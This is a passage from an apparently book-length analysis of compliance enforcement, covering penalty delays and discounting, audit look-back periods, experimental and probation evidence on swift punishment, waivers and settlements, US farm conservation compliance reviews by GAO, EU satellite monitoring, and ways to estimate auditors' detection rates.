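After an audit uncovers a violation, the authority still has to decide the case, collect any penalty and make the violator fix the problem. This can take years, and some violations never lead to a penalty.

### Three delays

Suppose a workshop starts pouring solvent down a drain to save the cost of disposal. Eighteen months later, the authority randomly selects it for an audit, then takes a year to rule that the workshop broke the law. The owner takes another 18 months to pay the fine and install a proper tank.

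Until it is audited, the workshop keeps polluting because the authority doesn't know about the pollution. The delay weakens deterrence because the owner has the savings now and any penalty is distant. Evidence may also disappear. But the owner has to live with not knowing whether an inspector will come. The authority can do little to shorten the delay except audit more. At a 1 percent sampling rate, a violator waits 100 years on average for an audit, so starting each audit a few months sooner barely reduces the harm.

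After the audit, the authority may know enough to stop the harm before it reaches a decision. If it says nothing until the case is closed, the workshop may keep polluting, and a party that made an honest mistake may repeat it. After the decision, the owner knows what he owes, and further delay makes the penalty cheaper for him and gives him time to move his money or close the company.

An authority can therefore limit the damage by ordering the workshop to stop as soon as the facts are clear and arguing about the fine later.

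At low sampling rates, correcting detected violations faster does little to reduce total harm. In the earlier example of a programme with 100,000 participants, 1,000 audits a year detected 240 of 30,000 violators. Taking an extra year to correct those 240 adds less than 1 percent to the annual harm from all violators. Speed matters much more if a single violation can be disastrous.

### What a late penalty is worth

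A person who can earn 10 percent a year on her money needs to set aside only £62 today to pay a £100 penalty in five years. In general, a penalty F due in T years has a present value of F / (1 + i)^T, where i is the yearly discount rate. The table shows the present value of a £100 penalty at three discount rates. The highest rate might apply to a business short of cash.

| Delay | 3% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
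|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £97 | £91 | £77 |
| 2 years | £94 | £83 | £59 |
| 5 years | £86 | £62 | £27 |
| 10 years | £74 | £39 | £7 |

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a five-year delay weakens deterrence as much as cutting the sampling rate from 1 percent to 0.62 percent. In the programme where the penalty had to be 625 times the gain, the delay would raise that to about 1,007 times.

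Delay weakens deterrence, but a low sanction rate weakens it more. Cutting the delay from five years to one would make each penalty worth 46 percent more. But if the authority did this by dropping difficult cases, and the sanction rate fell from 20 percent to below 14 percent, deterrence would be weaker than before.

Charging interest from the date of the violation is a simpler remedy. If the interest rate equals the party's discount rate, the delay does not weaken deterrence. With interest at 5 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, the £100 penalty would be worth £79 instead of £62. But interest does not help if the person who broke the rule has left the firm. If managers have a 15 percent chance of leaving each year, only 44 percent will still be in their jobs after five years, and a manager who expects to leave may ignore a fine that the firm will pay.

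The authority could also raise the penalty, although larger fines are harder to collect. Traxler and Dusek's *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues* found that a 10 percent increase in a speeding fine reduced the share of fines paid on time by 1.2 percentage points. Offsetting a five-year delay would require a 61 percent larger fine, which would reduce that share by about 7 points if the same relationship held for such a large increase.

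Reminders can get people to pay sooner. In *Salience and Timely Compliance*, Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2022) randomly added cover letters to 80,000 payment notices for speeding. Letters that stressed the penalty for paying late raised payment rates, while letters that stressed only the deadline did not.

### How far back an audit can look

A long look-back period gives the authority several chances to examine the same conduct. With a five-year look-back period and a 1 percent yearly sampling rate, a violation escapes all five draws with probability 0.99^5, or 95.1 percent, so the chance that the authority samples any given year's conduct is 4.9 percent. If the detection rate is 80 percent and the sanction rate is 20 percent, the penalty needed to deter a violation falls from 625 times the gain to about 128 times.

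Some of those audits would come years later, so their penalties deter less. If the first draw takes place a year after the violation and the discount rate is 10 percent, the five draws together are equivalent to a 3.7 percent chance of an immediate audit. A single draw after one year would be equivalent to a 0.9 percent chance. Even after discounting, the longer look-back period makes the threat about four times as strong.

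*Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments* (Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues, 2012) gives the period in which an audit can occur as three years in the United States and seven in Austria. *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions* (Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler, 2016) puts the Austrian limit at ten years. At a 1 percent yearly audit rate, the chance of at least one audit would be 3.0 percent over three years, 6.8 percent over seven and 9.6 percent over ten.

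These figures assume that each audit examines every year still open to audit, which takes longer than examining one. They also assume that participants keep their records. A firm with something to hide has an incentive to get rid of its records, so the penalty for missing records should be at least as large as the penalty for the violation they might have revealed.

Some violations leave no record. The inspectors in Oslo who compared staff lists with the people present could not learn who had worked there the year before. If the detection rate starts at 80 percent and halves each year, the chance that an audit finds a particular violation within five years is about 1.5 percent, compared with 3.9 percent if the evidence lasts.

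The law must also allow penalties for past years. If an auditor finds five years of false claims but can penalise only the latest year's, the audit doesn't make cheating in the earlier years any riskier. Even where the law allows penalties for all five years, a small firm may be unable to pay them at once.

### Why waiting might deter

Discounting implies people should cheat more when the audit is further away. Muehlbacher and colleagues tested this on 52 students at the University of Trento in Italy. Each earned €20 by solving crosswords, owed €6 in tax and put a payment of their choice in an envelope. The chance of an audit was one in six, and students caught underpaying owed the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount. On average, paying nothing saved €3 compared with paying in full.

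For some of the students, an experimenter outside the room immediately rolled a die to decide whether to open the envelope. The others had to return three weeks later for the roll. In the immediate group, 28 percent paid in full, compared with 59 percent in the delayed group. Among those who cheated, the typical payment was nothing in the immediate group and €4 in the delayed group.

Muehlbacher and colleagues think the students expected to dread the wait and paid in full to avoid it. With so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 57 percentage points. The researchers add that giving an exact audit date may have made the audit more prominent than it would be in real life.

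Kogler and colleagues ran a longer version in Vienna, where 126 students paid tax in 22 rounds with a 15 percent chance of an audit. Students who heard about audits and fines only at the end paid 69 percent of the tax they owed, while those who heard after every round paid 51 percent. The gap remained when the researchers left out the rounds just after an audit, so the bomb-crater effect does not fully explain it.

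The gap between the two groups developed over time, as students who learned immediately whether they had been audited paid less and less tax. Kogler and colleagues explain that people tend to give a rare event such as an audit too much weight when they have only read about it, and too little when they have seen many rounds pass without one. At the end of the experiment, the students who had waited to find out rated the chance of detection higher than the others did, although everyone had been told the same odds.

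The second explanation implies that an authority with a 1 percent sampling rate should leave participants unsure whether they were selected for as long as it can still audit that year's records. Telling them each year that they were not selected would give 99 percent of them regular proof that audits are rare.

The students who heard late also judged the authorities less fair and were more willing to say that cheating on tax can be justified. Kogler and colleagues warn that long uncertainty may increase honesty at first and undermine it later. Their experiment lasted half an hour, so it could not test this.

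In both experiments, the students who waited for the result also waited for the fine. Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, varied the two delays separately in a card game with 296 participants at Harvard. Players had four chances to cheat by looking at the card they were supposed to guess. Each time they cheated, they had a 25 percent chance of being caught, and those caught received a fine and a one-round suspension.

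| When players learned the result | When the penalty followed | Share of chances to cheat that players took |
|---|---|---|
| At once | At once | 38% |
| At once | Two rounds later | 53% |
| Two rounds later | At once | 50% |
| Two rounds later | After another two rounds | 38% |

Players who learned the result late and then paid the penalty at once seem to have cheated more than those who learned and paid immediately, although the difference was only marginally significant. If dread of the result were enough to deter cheating, they should have cheated less. Delaying both the result and the penalty was the only form of delay that did not weaken deterrence, and even then it worked no better than an immediate penalty.

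The second row is the clearest warning for a regulator, because players cheated most when they learned whether they would be penalised before any penalty took effect. This resembles the delay between a regulator's decision and the penalty, when a firm knows the outcome but gives the penalty less weight because it comes later. But the delays in the experiment lasted minutes, and when Buckenmaier and colleagues analysed men and women separately, the timing had a clear effect only on women.

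Most compliance penalties are financial, and people may also dread these less than other punishments. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, report that people strongly prefer to get a sanction over with, but that this preference is less clear when the sanction is financial.

### Swift punishment

Criminologists have long argued for swift and certain penalties instead. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, reason that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond more to a high chance of mild punishment now than to a small chance of severe punishment later. If that is also true of regulated parties, rare audits with late penalties are a particularly poor way to deter them.

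In 2004 a Hawaiian judge started HOPE, a programme for people on probation, most of them drug users. Each participant had a colour code and telephoned a hotline every morning. If the hotline named their colour, they had to take a drug test that day. Anyone who failed went straight to jail and within 72 hours saw a judge, who typically imposed a jail term of several days.

The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarised a randomised trial with 493 people in *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012). After a year, HOPE participants were 55 percent less likely than others on probation to have been arrested for a new crime and 72 percent less likely to use drugs.

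The agency then paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with 1,504 people. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that 40 percent of HOPE participants and 44 percent of the comparison group were arrested again, while 28 percent of HOPE participants and 26 percent of the comparison group had a new conviction. Neither difference was statistically significant. Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, combined 24 evaluations of such programmes and found only a very small reduction in reoffending.

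HOPE did improve some of the conduct that officers could easily check. In the larger trial, 30 percent of probationers in HOPE missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44 percent of the other probationers. Fewer of those in HOPE failed to pay their fees and fines. The Norwegian tax audits likewise seem to have improved compliance only on the item that auditors checked.

HOPE changed the chance and size of punishment as well as its speed, so we can't learn much about the effect of speed alone from either the early success or the later failure. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) is a cleaner test of how quickly punishment comes, using speed cameras in a Czech town near Prague. When the cameras were new, a backlog delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers arranged for staff to process 11,250 tickets in random order, so some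 went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks.

After receiving a ticket, drivers were 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed, and the effect lasted. It was about the same size whether the ticket came quickly or late. An early draft by Dušek and Traxler (2015) reported an effect more than twice as large for tickets received within a month, but the later analysis did not confirm it.

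Sending tickets quickly still had two benefits. A driver who gets a ticket three months sooner slows down three months sooner. Drivers were also more likely to pay on time, as a delay of four weeks or more reduced the rate of timely payment by 7 to 9 percent. Dušek and Traxler suggest that a late ticket makes drivers think the authority is unlikely to pursue an unpaid fine.

Other evidence on whether swift punishment deters is mixed. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, surveyed 252 students about drink-driving and found that the certainty and severity of punishment predicted offending, but its swiftness did not. Zettler, Morris and colleagues, in *Assessing the celerity of arrest on 3-year recidivism patterns*, compared similar defendants and found that a shorter time between offence and arrest went with fewer later arrests,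 as deterrence theory predicts. But police may catch careless offenders sooner, and these offenders may differ in other ways that affect whether they are arrested again.

None of these studies tests a delay of several years in a programme that audits 1 percent of participants. Beer and colleagues say more research is needed on the effect of the gap between filing a tax return and hearing of an audit. On present evidence, a regulator should act quickly mainly to stop harm and collect money, and should not expect speed to make up for a low chance of a penalty.

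### Waivers, appeals and settlements

An authority may waive a penalty, lose it on appeal or settle for less. Suppose its audits detect 100 violations. It waives 40 penalties, and 15 of the remaining 60 violators win on appeal. Of the other 45, 30 settle for 40 percent of the penalty and 15 pay in full. The sanction rate is 45 percent, but the authority collects only the equivalent of 27 full penalties. At a 1 percent sampling rate and an 80 percent detection rate, the full penalty would have to be 463 times the gain, compared with 125 times if every detected violator paid in full.

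Appeals are important because mistaken penalties can drive compliant people out of a programme, and cancelling those penalties does not weaken deterrence. Appeals do weaken deterrence when violators win on technicalities or appeal only to gain time. If a £100,000 fine carries no interest while an appeal is pending, a firm with a 10 percent discount rate gains about £17,400 from a two-year delay and might hire a lawyer for a hopeless case. Charging interest during the appeal removes that incentive.

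Settlements save legal costs and can stop harm sooner if the violator agrees to correct the fault at once. But advisers learn how much the authority usually accepts, and their clients will treat that figure as the real penalty. Keeping a settlement confidential also prevents publicity that might have deterred others.

Waivers can also lower the detection rate. An inspector who reports a violation has to do paperwork, face an angry owner and perhaps appear in court. Inspectors whose reports never lead to a penalty have little reason to do this, and may start giving informal advice or ignoring violations instead. If this cuts the detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, the chance of a penalty halves again. The authority would also record half as many violations, and could mistake this for better compliance.

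Hawken and Kleiman describe something similar in ordinary US probation. Officers had high caseloads, and imposing sanctions took a lot of time for both officers and judges, so many rules went unenforced. Both offenders and officials came to see probation as less than a real punishment.

An authority can guard against this by requiring inspectors to record every violation and letting someone else decide on the penalty. It can also send a second inspector to a random sample of the same sites to see what the first one left out.

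### When a waiver is justified

There is a good case for leniency towards honest error. Penalising it does not deter deliberate cheats, and the threat of a large fine may lead people to hide their mistakes. Correcting mistakes without a penalty can also teach people the rules, as it seems to have done in Norway.

The main objection to waiving penalties for mistakes is that cheats will claim to have made one. If half of them succeed, the penalty for deliberate violations must double to deter as much as before. Automatic forgiveness also gives people less reason to learn the rules.

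The authority should not waive a penalty if someone who had planned the violation, and knew the waiver policy, could have expected the same waiver. Any waiver should at least require the violator to correct the fault and repay the gain with interest. There should also be evidence of a mistake beyond the violator's word, such as an unclear form or records that show the error openly. Someone other than the inspector should decide and write down the reasons.

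A waiver for every first offence usually fails this test at low sampling rates, because the first violation an authority finds is rarely the first one committed. In the earlier example of a person who cheats every year for 40 years, auditors have a 27.5 percent chance of catching him at least once, but only a 4.1 percent chance of catching him more than once. An automatic first-offence waiver would let about 96 percent of such cheats escape any penalty.

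A reduced penalty may be a better choice for first offences. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) found that receiving a speeding ticket cut reoffending by 70 percent, and that a higher fine added little. A modest fine might therefore preserve much of the effect on the violator, although the study did not test whether it would deter people who had never received a ticket.

The authority can also check its waivers as a group. Some honest mistakes are likely to cost the person who makes them money, so if nearly all the errors that inspectors excuse as honest benefit the violator, many were probably deliberate.

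## Farm programmes that check a few percent of participants

Farm subsidy programmes offer good conditions for rare random checks. The agency can penalise a violation without going to court, by stopping payment, and some evidence lasts, since a drained marsh usually stays drained for years. In the United States, farm payments have depended on protecting soil and wetlands since 1985, but official reviews have found faults at every step of the checks, from the random draw to the penalty.

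### The bargain and who enforces it

Under the Food Security Act of 1985, farmers who want federal farm payments must follow an approved plan to limit erosion on land that erodes easily, and must not turn wetlands into cropland. The erosion plans rely on ordinary farming methods, such as leaving the last crop's remains on the field at planting time or sowing grass where water runs off a slope. Farmers who give up the payments don't have to meet these conditions.

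The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, has examined enforcement of these rules several times. GAO's *Agricultural Conservation* (2003) reported that more than $20 billion a year in payments and loans was at stake. In 1996, Congress removed crop insurance from the benefits a violator can lose. It added insurance subsidies to those benefits in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conservation Compliance and U.S. Farm Policy*.

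Two agencies of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforce the rules. The Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS) inspects the land, and the Farm Service Agency (FSA) controls the payments:

1. NRCS draws a random sample of tracts from FSA's records. A tract is a unit of farmland, from a few acres to several thousand.
2. NRCS field staff visit each tract to see whether the farmer is following the erosion plan and whether anyone has drained a wetland.
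3. If they find a violation, NRCS can excuse it because of hardship or bad weather, or because it is minor. The farmer keeps the payments and has 12 months to put the fault right.
4. If NRCS does not excuse the violation, it informs FSA, which works out how much to withhold.
5. The farmer can then appeal to an FSA county committee, whose members are mostly farmers elected by their neighbours. The committee can grant a good-faith waiver if it believes he did not mean to break the rules. He keeps the payments and again has 12 months to correct the fault.

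Field offices also check some tracts because of complaints, referrals or earlier waivers. In 2001 they added about 4,200 such tracts to a random sample of about 13,500.

### A sample with gaps

The random sample fell from 42,000 tracts in 1997 to about 13,000 a year from 1998, or 0.3 percent of the 4.5 million tracts that might be subject to the rules. At that rate, the average tract would be randomly checked about once every 350 years. Two conservation groups told GAO that the sample was too small to deter anyone, though they did not dispute that it was large enough to estimate national compliance.

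NRCS said it had cut the sample because it lacked resources, had more urgent work and had not found widespread violations. The last reason is weak if inspectors are missing many violations.

The sample also included many tracts where violations were unlikely. About a fifth came from a group that had little waterlogged soil and included permanent rangeland in dry parts of the country. Field offices recorded such tracts as compliant, and NRCS reported that 98 percent of the tracts it checked met the rules. GAO concluded that the selection inflated this figure, but the effect may have been small. If no violation was possible on a fifth of the tracts, a 2 percent violation rate for the whole sample means 2.5 percent for the rest. Violations that inspectors missed could have distorted the figure far more.

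A later fault left many farmers out of the draw. The department's inspector general found that for several years NRCS had asked FSA for the records of only one farm programme, although people in many others had to follow the same rules (USDA OIG, 2016). The random samples from 2012 to 2014 came from those records, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse (2016). In 2015 FSA supplied data on all its programmes, but left out ten states. That year's list also omitted people who took part only in NRCS programmes or received only crop insurance subsidies.

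Farmers in the ten missing states had received more than $4 billion in the 2014 fiscal year, and neither agency could explain why the states were left out. EWG, an environmental campaign group, lists Iowa, Indiana, Illinois, Minnesota and Missouri among them in *Keystone Cops Overseeing Conservation Compliance Program* (2016). The National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, an advocacy group, analysed USDA data and found that Iowa had reported more violations of the soil rules between 2003 and 2015 than all other states combined.

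USDA could have caught this error by comparing the payments on its sampling list with the total it had paid. The two agencies paid farmers more than $14 billion a year in this period, so the ten states accounted for over a quarter of the money. Any programme that samples from a list should make a similar comparison before each draw, because anyone missing from the list can't be selected.

### What inspectors missed

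For its 2003 review, GAO surveyed the officials responsible for compliance checks in about 2,500 NRCS field offices, and almost 80 percent replied. Nearly half of the offices skipped at least one required step. Staff in 36 percent of offices did not look for wetland violations during a check, and staff in 19 percent did not always record a violation when a farmer had failed to carry out an important part of the erosion plan.

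The nominal sampling rate was 0.3 percent a year, but some offices ignored wetlands. If those offices had an average share of the sample, a given tract had just under a 0.2 percent chance each year of being checked for a drained marsh.

Many checks also took place too late in the year. The critical period for soil is around planting time, when little of the last crop remains on the field and heavy rain may fall. In 2000 the Texas state office received its list of tracts on 31 March and took until 26 April to pass it on. Field offices in west Texas got their lists after 2 May, although the critical period there had ended in early April. Staff in 14 of the 20 offices GAO visited did not always check during the critical period, and they generally blamed late lists.

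Some reported checks may not have happened. One Colorado office had reported about 40 tracts as compliant over four years but could find no evidence that anyone had reviewed them. A Texas office inspected 166 acres of a 9,878-acre tract and reported the whole tract as compliant.

NRCS staff also visit farms to give technical advice, and they made about 2.1 million of these visits in 2000 and 2001. They were supposed to report any violations they noticed and give the farmer a year to correct them, but they did so only 22 times. Even if only one visit in 100 had involved a visible violation, staff would have had about 21,000 to report.

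Advisory visits outnumbered compliance checks by about 60 to one, so reporting what staff saw on them could have raised the chance of detection without extra trips. But staff feared that farmers would then stop asking for advice. Staff live and work in the same small communities as the farmers, and many disliked having to help people for most of the year and then report them. They might also have found fewer violations over time, since farmers with something to hide could avoid inviting an adviser.

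The results also varied widely from state to state. In 2000 and 2001, checks led to a violation or an NRCS waiver on 257 of 1,659 tracts (15.5 percent) in North Dakota, compared with 4 of 906 (0.4 percent) in neighbouring South Dakota. Landscape and weather could explain part of the gap, but a 35-fold difference suggests that inspectors were applying different standards.

The variation continued after GAO's 2003 review. The National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition found that 19 states reported no violations of the soil rules between 2003 and 2015, and another 18 reported ten or fewer. Iowa reported 760. Its inspectors may have been the most willing to record the violations they found, so the count doesn't show that Iowa's farmers broke the rules most often.

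GAO's *Farm Programs* (2021) focused on wetlands. By then, the national sample was supposed to include about 1 percent of the tracts subject to the wetland rules. In North and South Dakota, the states with the most wetland, NRCS identified fewer than five violators a year on about 417,000 tracts between 2014 and 2018. If it checked 1 percent of those tracts each year, it found at most about one violator per 800 checks.

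Such a low count could mean that almost everyone complied or that inspectors overlooked most violations. There is some reason to suspect the second. NRCS staff told GAO that they sometimes noticed possible violations during other work and did not report them, according to South Dakota News Watch's *Lack of enforcement allows some South Dakota farmers to illegally convert wetlands*. They thought reporting them could damage their relationship with farmers.

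### Waivers from fellow farmers

Even when NRCS found a violation and refused to excuse it, the farmer usually kept most of the money. Between 1993 and 2001, FSA granted waivers in 4,948 of 8,118 cases, or 61 percent, and county committees decided most of these. GAO published yearly totals of the payments that violators stood to lose and the payments they actually lost, which give the following averages:

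| Crop year | Tracts checked | Share with a violation | Average payments at stake per violator | Average payments lost per violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 53,878 | 3.9% | $6,000 | $1,600 |
| 1994 | 49,314 | 3.3% | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| 1995 | 44,983 | 1.4% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 1996 | 49,986 | 1.0% | $3,600 | $1,500 |
| 1997 | 49,636 | 0.4% | $8,300 | $1,500 |
| 1998 | 15,385 | 1.3% | $14,500 | $2,700 |
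| 1999 | 14,136 | 1.3% | $20,200 | $1,500 |
| 2000 | 17,259 | 0.9% | $24,700 | $3,200 |
| 2001 | 17,708 | 0.7% | $37,600 | $1,700 |

The average amount at stake rose sixfold between 1993 and 2001, but the average amount lost hardly changed. Becker remarked that courts may refuse to convict when a punishment seems too severe, which would explain this pattern. A change in the law in 1996 probably contributed. Until then, FSA could reduce a violator's payments by degrees. Afterwards, for most violations, a committee had to either let the farmer keep all his payments or make him ineligible for them.

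With a 0.3 percent chance of a random check and an average loss of $1,700, a violator's expected penalty was about $5 a year, even if inspectors found every violation. If violators had lost all the payments at stake, the expected penalty would have been about $113 a year.

GAO examined 48 waivers granted by committees and found no clear explanation in the records of 34. In 2001 one Nebraska committee waived eight violations by a single farmer, although NRCS had already waived 16 of his violations since 1999. Some NRCS staff said they had less incentive to record violations when FSA was likely to waive the penalty. If they recorded fewer violations as a result, the waivers lowered the detection rate as well as the sanction rate, but GAO did not measure how many went unrecorded for this reason.

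The pattern was much the same between 2010 and 2018, when FSA granted 243 of 301 requests for good-faith waivers, or 81 percent, according to GAO. South Dakota News Watch reports that GAO also examined a sample of 69 waiver cases from the Dakotas and found that committees accepted that every farmer had acted in good faith. In 14 of these cases, the committee knew that the farmer had broken the wetland rules before.

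Long delays in detecting violations make committees more reluctant to penalise farmers. Steve Morris, a GAO director, told South Dakota News Watch that a violation might go unnoticed for more than ten years. The farmer could then have to repay all the farm payments received in that time, possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars, and committees sometimes fear that this is too severe. A long look-back period adds to deterrence only if officials are willing to enforce the repayment.

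Suppose a farmer who receives $30,000 a year in payments drains a marsh and earns an extra $1,000 a year from the land. NRCS checks 1 percent of tracts a year and always detects a violation on a tract it checks. If it catches him, he must repay everything he has received since he drained the marsh. Over ten years, his expected repayment is about $15,500, which is more than the $10,000 he could gain. If committees waive 81 percent of penalties, his expected repayment falls to about $3,000, and draining the marsh is profitable. In this example, a 1 percent sampling rate would be high enough to deter him if committees enforced the penalties.

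### What USDA has corrected

USDA fixed much of the sampling and record-keeping after the 2003 review. According to GAO, NRCS introduced an online system that gives state offices their list of tracts in January, in time for the spring checks. In 2004, NRCS raised the sample to more than 17,000 tracts and told field offices to replace any that were not subject to the rules. In 2005, field offices replaced 20.7 percent of the random sample.

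NRCS found that its staff had not returned in 2003 to 31 percent of the tracts that received waivers in 2002, so it programmed the new system to flag these tracts automatically. State and county officials told GAO that oversight had improved, although confusion over the system's codes led some states to report too many or too few violations.

The waivers proved harder to fix. In 2005 FSA reminded its offices to document the reasons for good-faith waivers. When GAO examined 19 waivers from 2004 and 2005, 14 still had no clear explanation. That year, good-faith waivers restored 91 percent of the benefits that violators would otherwise have lost. Committee members still felt pressure to excuse their neighbours, and GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented. FSA tightened its guidance again in September 2021, which satisfied GAO, but a lower waiver rate would be better evidence that committees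 are following the guidance.

After the inspector general's findings in 2016, the agencies promised to agree on who was responsible for the sample and which data to use. When Agri-Pulse asked in May of that year whether the agencies had met their first deadlines, NRCS did not immediately reply.

In March 2024 NRCS added risk-based criteria for selecting tracts, as GAO had recommended. One of GAO's suggestions was to use farmers' reports of planted acreage, since an unexplained increase might mean that someone has drained a wetland. Risk-based selection should help inspectors find more violations per visit, but NRCS will still need a separate random sample to measure compliance.

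One of GAO's 2021 recommendations, that NRCS staff consistently report any possible violations they see, was still open in January 2025. GAO had attributed the figure of 22 waivers from 2.1 million visits to inconsistent reporting. NRCS replied that it might lack the legal authority to do this and that reporting would damage its relations with farmers. GAO disagreed about the authority.

However, USDA (2024) told a hunting and conservation council in a letter that NRCS had carried out all the recommendations directed at it. This may be technically correct, because the one recommendation still open was addressed by GAO to the Secretary of Agriculture, even though NRCS staff would have to do the reporting. USDA also wrote that NRCS continues to tell staff to follow its existing policy on possible violations.

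### Whether the checks deter farmers

Soil and wetland losses did fall sharply after 1985. GAO cites USDA figures showing that farmers converted an average of 235,000 acres of wetland a year between 1974 and 1983, and 27,000 acres a year between 1992 and 1997. Erosion on the most vulnerable cropland fell by 35 percent between 1982 and 1997.

Other changes could explain much of this. About half of the country's original wetlands were already gone by 1985, and many of those left may not have been worth draining. New machinery let farmers plant with less ploughing, which saved them money and protected the soil. The government paid some farmers to adopt conservation methods, and other environmental laws may have influenced them too.

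Erosion also fell on cropland as a whole, from about 7 to about 5 tons per acre, a drop of nearly 30 percent. Most of that land was not subject to the erosion rules. The comparison with the 35 percent fall on vulnerable land is rough, because the figures are rounded and the 35 percent covers only erosion by water. But if the rules had been the main cause of that fall, the gap between the two declines would probably be wider.

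A 2001 USDA study estimated that the rules discouraged the conversion of up to 3.3 million acres of wetland. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of the whole programme, and random checks are only one part of that. Farmers had to adopt an erosion plan to receive payments, and NRCS helped them carry it out. Some may have complied because a neighbour could report them, or because they felt they owed something in return for the money.

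The 1998 cut in the sample is weak evidence that fewer checks led to more violations. The number of checks fell by more than two-thirds, and the share that found a violation rose from 0.4 to 1.3 percent, but farmers had little time to learn of the cut and react to it. NRCS also changed its record system that year, and the unusually low figure for 1997 might reflect poor recording. By 2001 the violation rate had fallen by half, although the sample was still small.

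The states missing from the random checks in 2015 cannot provide a test either, because farmers there presumably did not know their state was missing and so had no reason to behave differently.

These official reviews provide strong evidence of weak enforcement, though the waivers do not prove that most farmers ignored the rules. The reviews provide almost no evidence about how much a working 1 percent programme would deter, because none of them compared similar farmers who knew they faced different chances of a check. The low violation counts are not evidence that the checks work.

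### Graded penalties and satellite checks in the European Union

The European Union attaches similar conditions to its farm payments but has used smaller penalties. Its 2014 control rules required national agencies to check at least 5 percent of the farmers who claimed the main payments for land, choosing some at random and most by risk. Agencies had to check at least 1 percent of farmers for compliance with the environmental, health and animal welfare conditions.

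A farmer who broke one of these conditions through negligence normally lost 3 percent of the year's payments, though the agency could reduce this to 1 percent or raise it to 5 percent. A deliberate violation normally led to a 20 percent cut, and in the worst cases the farmer could lose all of the payments. Officials could therefore withhold part of a farmer's payments, while US committees had to choose between full payment and none.

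Smaller penalties may be easier to impose, but they do not necessarily deter more. For a farmer who receives €30,000 a year, a 3 percent cut is €900, which at a 1 percent sampling rate is an expected penalty of €9 a year. A 20 percent cut raises it to €60. An American farmer with $30,000 in payments would lose the full year's money but has an 81 percent chance of a waiver, so the expected penalty at the same sampling rate is about $57. Graded cuts would therefore deter negligence as much as the American penalty does, even with its waivers, only if they made inspectors much more willing to report it.

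In 2018 the EU began letting agencies replace sampled field visits with satellite monitoring of every parcel under a payment scheme, and since 2023 it has required them to run such a system for area-based payments. Satellites photograph each field every few days, and software looks for signs of activities such as mowing or ploughing. If the images are inconclusive, the agency can ask the farmer for a geotagged photograph or send someone to look.

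Satellite monitoring raises the sampling rate to nearly 100 percent for anything visible from above, so the detection rate becomes the main limit. An inspector who visits in late spring may arrive too late to see bare soil, but archived satellite images cover the weeks when it was bare. Satellite images can't show a farmer's pesticide records or how he treats the animals in his barn, so an agency must still send inspectors to check these.

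## Measuring whether the audits deter

Audits may find few violations because participants are honest, because inspectors miss most violations, or because the sample leaves out the people who break the rules. Suppose 1,000 random audits find 20 violations. If the inspectors catch every violation, the violation rate is 2 percent. If they catch one in ten, the rate is 20 percent. If half of the sampled participants were never subject to the rule, the rate among the other half is twice as high in either case. Any of these explanations could account for the handful of violators that farm inspectors found each year in the Dakotas, and more audits of the same kind would not show which is right.

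### Telling good compliance from poor detection

An authority can estimate its detection rate by auditing some cases twice. Suppose two inspectors visit the same 200 sites, and the second doesn't know the first one's results. The first finds 10 violations, the second finds 16, and 8 are on both lists. The first therefore found 8 of the second's 16, which suggests a detection rate of 50 percent and a true total of about 20 violations. This assumes that the first inspector's chance of finding a violation doesn't depend on whether the second finds it. But both tend to find the obvious violations and miss the well-hidden ones, so the true detection rate is probably lower.

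Checking the paperwork again is cheaper than a second visit but reveals less. GAO reviewed 60 waivers that five Nebraska farm offices had granted for supposedly minor faults, and found that 28 had gone to farmers who had failed to carry out a major soil-saving practice. But in 7 of the 20 offices it visited, the files held a worksheet that recorded the decision but not when the inspector had visited or what he had seen, so only another visit could have tested those decisions.

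The IRS's method of comparing examiners with one another raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). That implies that examiners find about 52 percent of the underreported tax. Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* cautions that the method adjusts every examiner's results up to the level of those who recommend the largest increases, and some of those increases may be wrong. In ordinary audits between 2015 and 2019, only 63 percent of the extra tax that examiners recommended remained after appeals and other reductions. The IRS told GAO in July 2025 that it was working on a new method.

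Independent data can also show whether the fault lies with the inspectors or the sample. If satellite images show drained marshes on farms that inspectors passed, the inspectors are missing violations. If the images show more drained marshes on farms outside the sample than inside it, the sample is unrepresentative. In tax, *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* combines the IRS's random audits with other data and finds that the audits missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and through businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns. A second examiner using the same procedures would probably have missed it too.

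The most direct test is to plant violations. Suppose the authority slips 50 false records into the files that auditors will examine, without telling them which, and the auditors find 40. The estimated detection rate for violations of that kind is 80 percent, with a margin of error from about 67 to 89 percent. This may overstate how many real violations auditors catch, since a firm with millions at stake may hide a violation far better than the person who plants one. Some violations, such as draining a marsh, can't be planted, but an authority can send inspectors to sites where it already knows of a violation.

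### What a clean sample proves

If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen records and finds no violations, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 5 percent. If 5 percent of all the records contained a violation, the chance of finding none in 59 would be 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent, and at any higher violation rate the chance would be lower.

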